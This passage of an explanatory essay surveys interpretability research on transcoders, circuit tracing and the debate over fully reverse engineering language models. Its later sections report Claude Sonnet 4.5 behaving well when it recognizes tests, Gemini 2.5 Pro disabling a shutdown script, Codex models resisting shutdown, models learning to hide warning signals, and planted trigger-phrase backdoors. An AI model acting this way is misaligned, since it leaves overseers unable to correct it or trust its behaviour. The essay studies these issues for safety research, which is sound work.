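where $d_i$ is the vector that feature i writes and $e_j$ is the vector with which feature j reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. If $d_i\cdot e_j$ is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 4, it contributes 2, and the 0.5 is the same for every text. This restores some of what researchers could do with attention-only models. The later feature still has a ReLU, so it fires only if the contributions add up to enough, but that is one condition per feature instead of dozens.

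Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the fixed connections are informative by picking a random feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and trying to work out its meaning without reading any text that activated it. They traced its strongest inputs back to features for semicolons, opening parentheses, surnames and years such as 1973, and guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in lists of citations. They then read passages that activated it, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which confirmed the guess.

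They also reused the sentences about wars from Hanna and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 compares years. The important features in MLP layer 10 were simpler than the neurons. Each fired on start years in a certain range and raised the logits of later years. Up to 23 features did the task better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th made performance drop sharply, because it raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the whole transcoder did worse than the original layer.

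Transcoder features were about as readable as SAE features. In a blind rating of 50 features of each type from Pythia 410M, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features had a clear meaning.

### Tracing a sum

In a deep model, several layers often strengthen the same feature one after another, so a circuit built from one transcoder per layer fills up with near copies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the stream at one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer ℓ is a sum over all features up to that point:

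$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell'\to\ell}\,z^{\,\ell'}$$

For a given prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling, as Elhage and colleagues did. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. They draw these contributions as a graph and remove the parts that matter least for the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the features.

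One of their examples is the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. At the two numbers, some features represent the last digit, others the exact number and others its approximate size.
2. At the equals sign, one group of features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These activate features for a sum that ends in 5.
3. Other features combine the approximate sizes and activate a feature for a sum of about 92.
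4. Both paths feed features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of "95".

The features for pairs of digits, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, have to exist for the same reason that one standard neuron can't recognize two basketball players. A feature that fired directly on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 would also have to fire on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which don't end in 5. A lookup table can evidently be readable when its entries are few and follow a pattern, as sums of digits do, unlike athletes' names.

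The researchers checked the graph by intervening on the original model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the path for the last digit weakened and the path for approximate size hardly changed. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92.

With arithmetic, the team could also check its labels by plotting every feature over all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. The plots showed that a feature they had labeled "the sum ends in 5", based on ordinary text, was really a feature for "6 plus 9". Such mistakes would be much harder to notice in a graph about a less orderly subject.

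Freezing attention leaves much of the model's computation unexplained. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show that an induction head found the name by looking for what followed the earlier "Aunt", a mechanism researchers could already explain in 2021.

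### What the reconstructions leave out

Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active at each token, and an average reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. For Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features, with 235 active at each token, had an error of 21.7 percent.

These errors add up when the dictionary replaces every MLP layer at once. The 18-layer model with these replacements gave the same top prediction as the original on only half of the test prompts. The prompts were deliberately hard, since they included only cases where the original model had predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

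The graphs avoid this problem by adding the missing part back as a constant for each prompt, so the output matches exactly. The missing part appears in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no explanation. In one case, the model refused a request to write malware after some words in the request were scrambled. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

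The size of the error is a poor guide to how much it matters. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream, using one dictionary for all layers of a model and keeping the 32 most active features at each position. They measured the share of variance that the reconstruction missed and how much the model's loss rose when they replaced the residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction.

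| Model | Variance missed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.3% | 0.76 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 10.6% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.0% | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 0.35 |

The Llama reconstruction missed the most variance but harmed the model's performance the least. Some of what an SAE misses must therefore be unimportant to performance, and some of what it captures may be too.

### Merged features and skipped steps

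The penalty on activation can also distort which features the dictionary learns. Suppose a text mentions New York, and the model represents "New York" and "US city" in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate features incur a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions reproduces the same vector with an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training then favors a "New York" feature that includes "US city", and the general feature stops firing on New York. This is called feature absorption, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

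Splitting and absorption make it hard to find a single feature for a general concept. When the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. The team therefore groups related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and some judgment. The problem may depend on how researchers train the dictionary, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that neither splitting nor absorption appeared in its transcoders by default.

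The same reduction in the sparsity penalty can make a cross-layer transcoder skip steps. Suppose an early layer recognizes Michael Jordan, and a later layer uses this to write "plays basketball". Two features, one per layer, would describe this computation, but a single early feature could write both vectors, each to the right layer. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes, so the single feature's penalty is 29 to 50 percent smaller than the pair's. The outputs would be correct, but the graph would show one step where the model takes two.

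Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The result is much easier to read, but it no longer shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other across layers.

The main reply to such worries is evidence from interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The graphs also passed many individual checks like the one on addition. These checks are less demanding than they look, because with attention frozen, a direct connection between two features is almost certain to hold. They mainly test whether the effect continues as predicted from the second feature to a third.

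In a broader test, the team disturbed the original model and its substitute in the same way and compared how they responded. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the normalized squared error between them was already about 40 percent, and it grew considerably over further layers.

### Neurons in disguise

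Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the model's own neurons to see what transcoders learn. A gated neuron has two input vectors. Their sum is roughly the direction the neuron responds to with large positive activations, and their difference is roughly the direction it responds to with negative ones. The researchers called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

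In the late layers of Gemma models, neuron features made up 6 to 37 percent of the dictionary, depending on model size, but accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. The pattern was similar across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Much of what researchers had learned from late-layer transcoders was therefore already visible in neurons. This is consistent with the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found.

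To see which features are more than an accident of training, they trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a close match. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Features in dictionary | Stable | Stable and match a neuron | Stable but match no neuron |
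|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Only about 2 percent of the features in the largest dictionary, or about 22,000, were stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that this is close to the 20,480 units the layer already has, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a wider dictionary seems to offer little. But stable features that match no neuron, shown in the last column, became five times as common as the dictionary grew, as we would expect if it was gradually capturing real features in superposition.

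Their next test compares Jacobians, and the result weakens that reading. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each input number changes each output number. If a transcoder works the way the layer does, the two Jacobians should match. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder for layer 22 scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored 0.05. A feature can help reproduce the layer's output on ordinary text and still respond differently from the layer to small changes in the input.

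The training objective also doesn't fully determine which features the substitute learns. When features started at random directions, as they normally do, 11 percent ended up even roughly aligned with a neuron's input direction. When the researchers started them at neuron directions instead, 92 percent did, and training reached the same loss faster. Two very different dictionaries can therefore reproduce the layer equally well, and we can't use reconstruction error to decide which one is right.

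Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders were clearly better substitutes for the MLP layers than neurons when only strong neuron activations were kept. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then trained a single matrix to correct the output of the remaining neurons, which brought the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did. The neurons still reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders, so part of what transcoders capture seems to have little effect on predictions.

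Learned features have also done badly in a more practical comparison. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs did no better than logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, at detecting properties of text across 113 tasks. When Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to eight transcoders, strong neuron activations did at least as well as the transcoders in every model. A defender of SAEs can answer that a classifier detects only what someone has thought to look for, and that nobody would have trained one to detect base64 that contains ordinary text.

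Transcoders also make neurons easier to understand in some cases. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to other things too. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. The strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but neurons were noticeably harder to interpret across their full range of activations.

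An alternative is to write the model's own weights as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which should matter for any one text. Since the parts are meant to add up to the original weights, there would be no separate network that could work differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues listed one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, among approaches that had shown initial success at small scale by early 2025.

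### The early layers

The argument that neurons are enough depends on late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are almost absent from the early layers and account for more than half of the activations only from about the middle layer onward. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, so copying them helps a transcoder less. However, the share of neuron features in the early layers also varies with how they train the transcoder.

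Tests on two-word phrases give similar evidence. The researchers took 1,500 phrases from web text and, for each one, picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The neurons scored very well on the usual measure, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But in the text that activated each unit most, the transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases and the neuron in almost none. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in neurons for "social security", and here the transcoder often gives a phrase its own feature where no neuron does. Transcoders may be less necessary for mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons fired on the right phrase 20.1 percent of the time.

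Transcoders can also make parts of the first MLP layer readable from weights. Multiplying a feature's reading vector by the embedding matrix gives a score for every token. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to the endings of Polish and other European surnames.

Recognizing a particular person is harder, as an example from the circuit tracing study shows. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another runs from the name to features for basketball. At "Jordan", the researchers found a feature for the full name already in layer 1, this model's first layer with an MLP. They grouped it with features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features, including one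 that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The later steps were easy to describe, but the lookup itself still looked complicated.

The layer 1 feature also may not show that the model recognizes Michael Jordan in one step. Google DeepMind's experiments on Pythia made that very unlikely for athletes' names in that model. A cross-layer feature can write to every later MLP layer, so this one may combine steps that the original model carries out over several layers. Per-layer transcoders can't merge steps in this way. Training a cross-layer transcoder also takes a lot of compute, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 9 billion parameters. Researchers still use per-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses ones with 163,840 features. If per-layer transcoders trained from different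 starting weights all had a Michael Jordan feature in layer 1, and its Jacobian matched the layer's, that would be good reason to believe that the layer itself recognizes the name.

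## Does interpretability need MLP layers to be understood in full?

Nobody can yet explain how the early layers of a language model connect "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball. How much that matters depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers may be able to ignore how a model looks up facts if they want to know whether it recognizes that it is being tested, but probably not if they want to show that it contains no hidden rule.

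### The advice to leave early layers unexplained

After the athlete project failed, Nanda and colleagues advised other researchers to treat early MLP layers much like the token embedding. Researchers take the embedding vector for "cat" as given, without asking why it holds those particular numbers, and study what it represents and how later layers use it. They suggested doing the same with the vector that forms at the last token of a name, and starting the search for a circuit there.

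Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. An embedding table has about 50,000 rows, so a program can go through all of them, but there are vastly more possible token sequences. They think this weakens the comparison only slightly if researchers consider only the names of known people and things.

They also think little is lost by not looking inside the early MLP layers. In their prompts, the early layers at the athlete's name hardly responded to the text before it, so looking up facts seems to be all the MLP layers there could be doing. That argument works less well for words like "the", where early layers do use distant text, than it does for names. Their other reason is that they expect most of the computation that matters for safety to take place in the middle and late layers.

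Some evidence from 2026 fits the forecast. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small, changing set of internal representations of the concepts a model is currently reasoning with. The researchers looked for representations that the model can put into words, and found that these had other properties that neuroscientists associate with a global workspace, a store of information that many processes in the brain can use. According to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), these representations lie in a band of intermediate layers. If most reasoning passes through such a set, there is less need to interpret the early layers. But because the search started from what the model can put into words, it provides little evidence about reasoning that the model can't put into words.

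### What a sealed box can hide

If we don't understand the mechanism, it is hard to verify that we have found every fact the layers add. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem and suggest checking by measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for.

Checking how much the average loss rises works for common facts but not for rare ones. Suppose a layer contains a rule that matters at one token in a million, and leaving it out raises the loss at that token by 10, a huge error. The average loss rises by only 0.00001. The SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 3B raised the loss by 0.35, which is 35,000 times as much.

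Rare rules are also the ones that worry safety researchers. An attacker could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The phrase's effect might be visible in the later layers once it appeared, but a researcher who studies only the output of the early layers has to come across the phrase first. Someone who could read the weights might be able to list the trigger phrases. This is why, as Barez and colleagues report, supporters of full reverse engineering argue that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems.

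In a comment on the athlete project, Lawrence Chan hoped that the gap might not matter, because perhaps no "interesting" cognition depends largely on memorization that nobody can interpret. Researchers could then recognize the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if they never learned how the model stores those facts or what all of them are. Chan compared this to an older hope that an AI system's important reasoning would stay at a level people can follow, as in the Go program AlphaGo, whose strength comes largely from a search procedure that people understand.

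Engineers wrote AlphaGo's search procedure, so they knew where the readable part of the system ended. Nobody designed such a boundary into language models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one step is a lookup of "6 plus 9", so recall and reasoning can be closely linked. That lookup is still small enough to read.

Another exchange under the same post raises a problem that would remain even if Chan is right. Roger Dearnaley proposed retraining the five MLP layers to change one athlete's sport, with attention frozen and a penalty on changes to the weights. The weights that moved would show where the layers keep the fact, and repeating this for many athletes would show how widely the layers spread each fact. Nanda replied that, as with the fact-editing method ROME, the change might only outweigh the old fact instead of removing it. That hardly matters for an athlete's sport, but it would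 matter a great deal if a developer wanted to remove instructions for making a weapon, because someone might still be able to recover them.

### Summarizing millions of neurons

Being able to read every neuron in a model would not be enough to understand the model. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that large teams of contractors could label every neuron in a model such as GPT-3, but the labels would still need further structure or summary before anyone could make statements about the model as a whole. At 20 words per neuron, descriptions of GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons would total 94 million words, or about three years of full-time reading.

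AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, arguing that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp, and that people can't explain their own decisions in detail either.

How serious this is depends on what the layers contain. A short description can capture a general rule, however many neurons carry it out, but not a million unrelated facts. Any summary of those facts short enough to read, such as "these layers store facts about people", has to leave the facts out. The advice to treat early layers as an embedding is in effect such a summary. It is reasonable if the layers contain only unrelated facts, but nobody can verify that they do.

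AI systems can write the labels, and some can now propose explanations of whole circuits. But if a single model writes all the explanations, they can all share its mistakes. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample, for instance 5 percent. Checking 5 percent of GPT-3's neurons at a minute each would take one person about two years.

### How the aims of research shifted

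In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped that progress on MLP layers would open a path to a "holistic understanding" of large language models. A year and a half later, the Google DeepMind team took its failure with athletes as evidence against trying to reverse engineer everything. It still wanted to explain as much of a model as it could, while leaving many parts as black boxes.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which it hoped would make any activation readable. It judged progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few active features, but later decided that this had taught it little. It learned more from practical tests. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but the SAE classifier generally did no better. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody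 thought to look for, but that other methods work better when researchers know what they want to find.

By July 2025, the stated ambition was more modest. The introduction to Rob Wiblin's interview with Nanda, recorded that month, suggests that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help if other techniques fill the gaps. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) still described reverse engineering as necessary, because AI systems and humans use different representations. Nanda was one of the review's many co-authors, but it combined their views and did not claim that each of them agreed with all of it.

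In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda announced that the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length. It now wanted each project to have a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that stands in for the real goal. It also wanted researchers to try the simplest methods first, including some that don't look inside the model.

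In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also says it thinks these models contain some readable structure that accounts for the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also helps performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to ignore the tail or to put limits on how much it can matter. If the team's guess about athletes is right, much of what early MLP layers do is part of the tail.

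### The defense of full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug by adding print statements to a program. Each one reveals a little, and the programmer can build up a wrong picture from them. A debugger shows the program's whole state, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that if people know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or to give warning before it fails.

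Gao says the field can measure its progress toward this goal. One test replaces a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another, called causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest forms of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions.

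Gao still sees progress. In 2022, the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small contained more than two dozen attention heads and left the MLP layers unexplained. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. But Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018.

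One commenter objected that the goal is out of reach. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, the commenter argued, a researcher would have to rule out any hidden structure that could change the answer, which requires understanding the model in full detail. The commenter saw little difference between settling for a good but incomplete argument and taking the pragmatic approach. Incomplete arguments are also risky because models can compensate when researchers remove a part, as GPT-2's attention heads do.

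A supporter of Gao's position argued that partial methods are limited because, if developers use a warning signal to train a model, the model may learn to hide the signal while the problem remains. Someone who understands the cause can correct it directly and may be harder to fool.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the pragmatic approach favors projects that score well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. It argues that this happens because interpretability projects take extra effort but have to compete with methods that never look inside the model. DeepMind's team does not want all ambitious work to stop, and says it can't rule out that such work will succeed with more time. It thinks too few researchers take the pragmatic approach, though it admits this is hard to judge.

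### Safety questions answered with partial understanding

The team's main example is a problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Its rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represents this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

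The researchers didn't need to know which MLP neurons detected that the situation was a test. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) stresses that this simple method did better than more complex ones. SAEs did not beat it, despite years of work on them.

But the 8 percent is hard to interpret, because the direction might also contain something related to bad behavior. In that case, subtracting it could have caused the misconduct instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't believe this happened but says researchers should check for it. Knowing what the MLP layers read from that direction and write along it would help settle the question.

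In another test, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors who didn't know the goal to find it. DeepMind's team credits SAEs with helping to extract the goal, which shows that a partial account of a model's features can reveal something that isn't obvious from its behavior. However, the auditors also had a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were plainly suspicious. Some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents, which might not work on a goal that arose on its own.

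Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown did, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown, and because those models are closed, DeepMind's team could only guess why.

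In all three cases, researchers had already seen the behavior or knew to look for it. The cases are good evidence that researchers can investigate such behavior without a full account of the MLP layers, but they don't test whether anyone would find a rule that almost never applies.

### Findings that would change minds

Nanda and colleagues asked for concrete cases where solving a practical problem requires understanding how features in superposition are computed. A convincing case would be a planted rule that a researcher finds in the MLP weights after probes, steering and the model's written reasoning have all failed to reveal it. An interpretable GPT-1 would also count against treating early layers as black boxes, if its explanations covered the early MLP layers and passed the strict tests.

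Supporters of full understanding should lose confidence if those tests still give scores of zero after years of serious work on small models. They should also reconsider if partial methods reliably find rare planted rules in blind trials, even in models trained to hide them.

The fact-storing layers from Stanford could make such a trial fairer, because their builders know what each layer contains. Garcia and colleagues could hide a few harmful entries in a layer's list of facts, then ask one team to find them from the layer's outputs and another to find them from its weights. Each entry would need to depend on several tokens, or the first team could try every token in the vocabulary. The result might not apply to ordinary models, though, because trained layers store facts more compactly, and nobody knows how.
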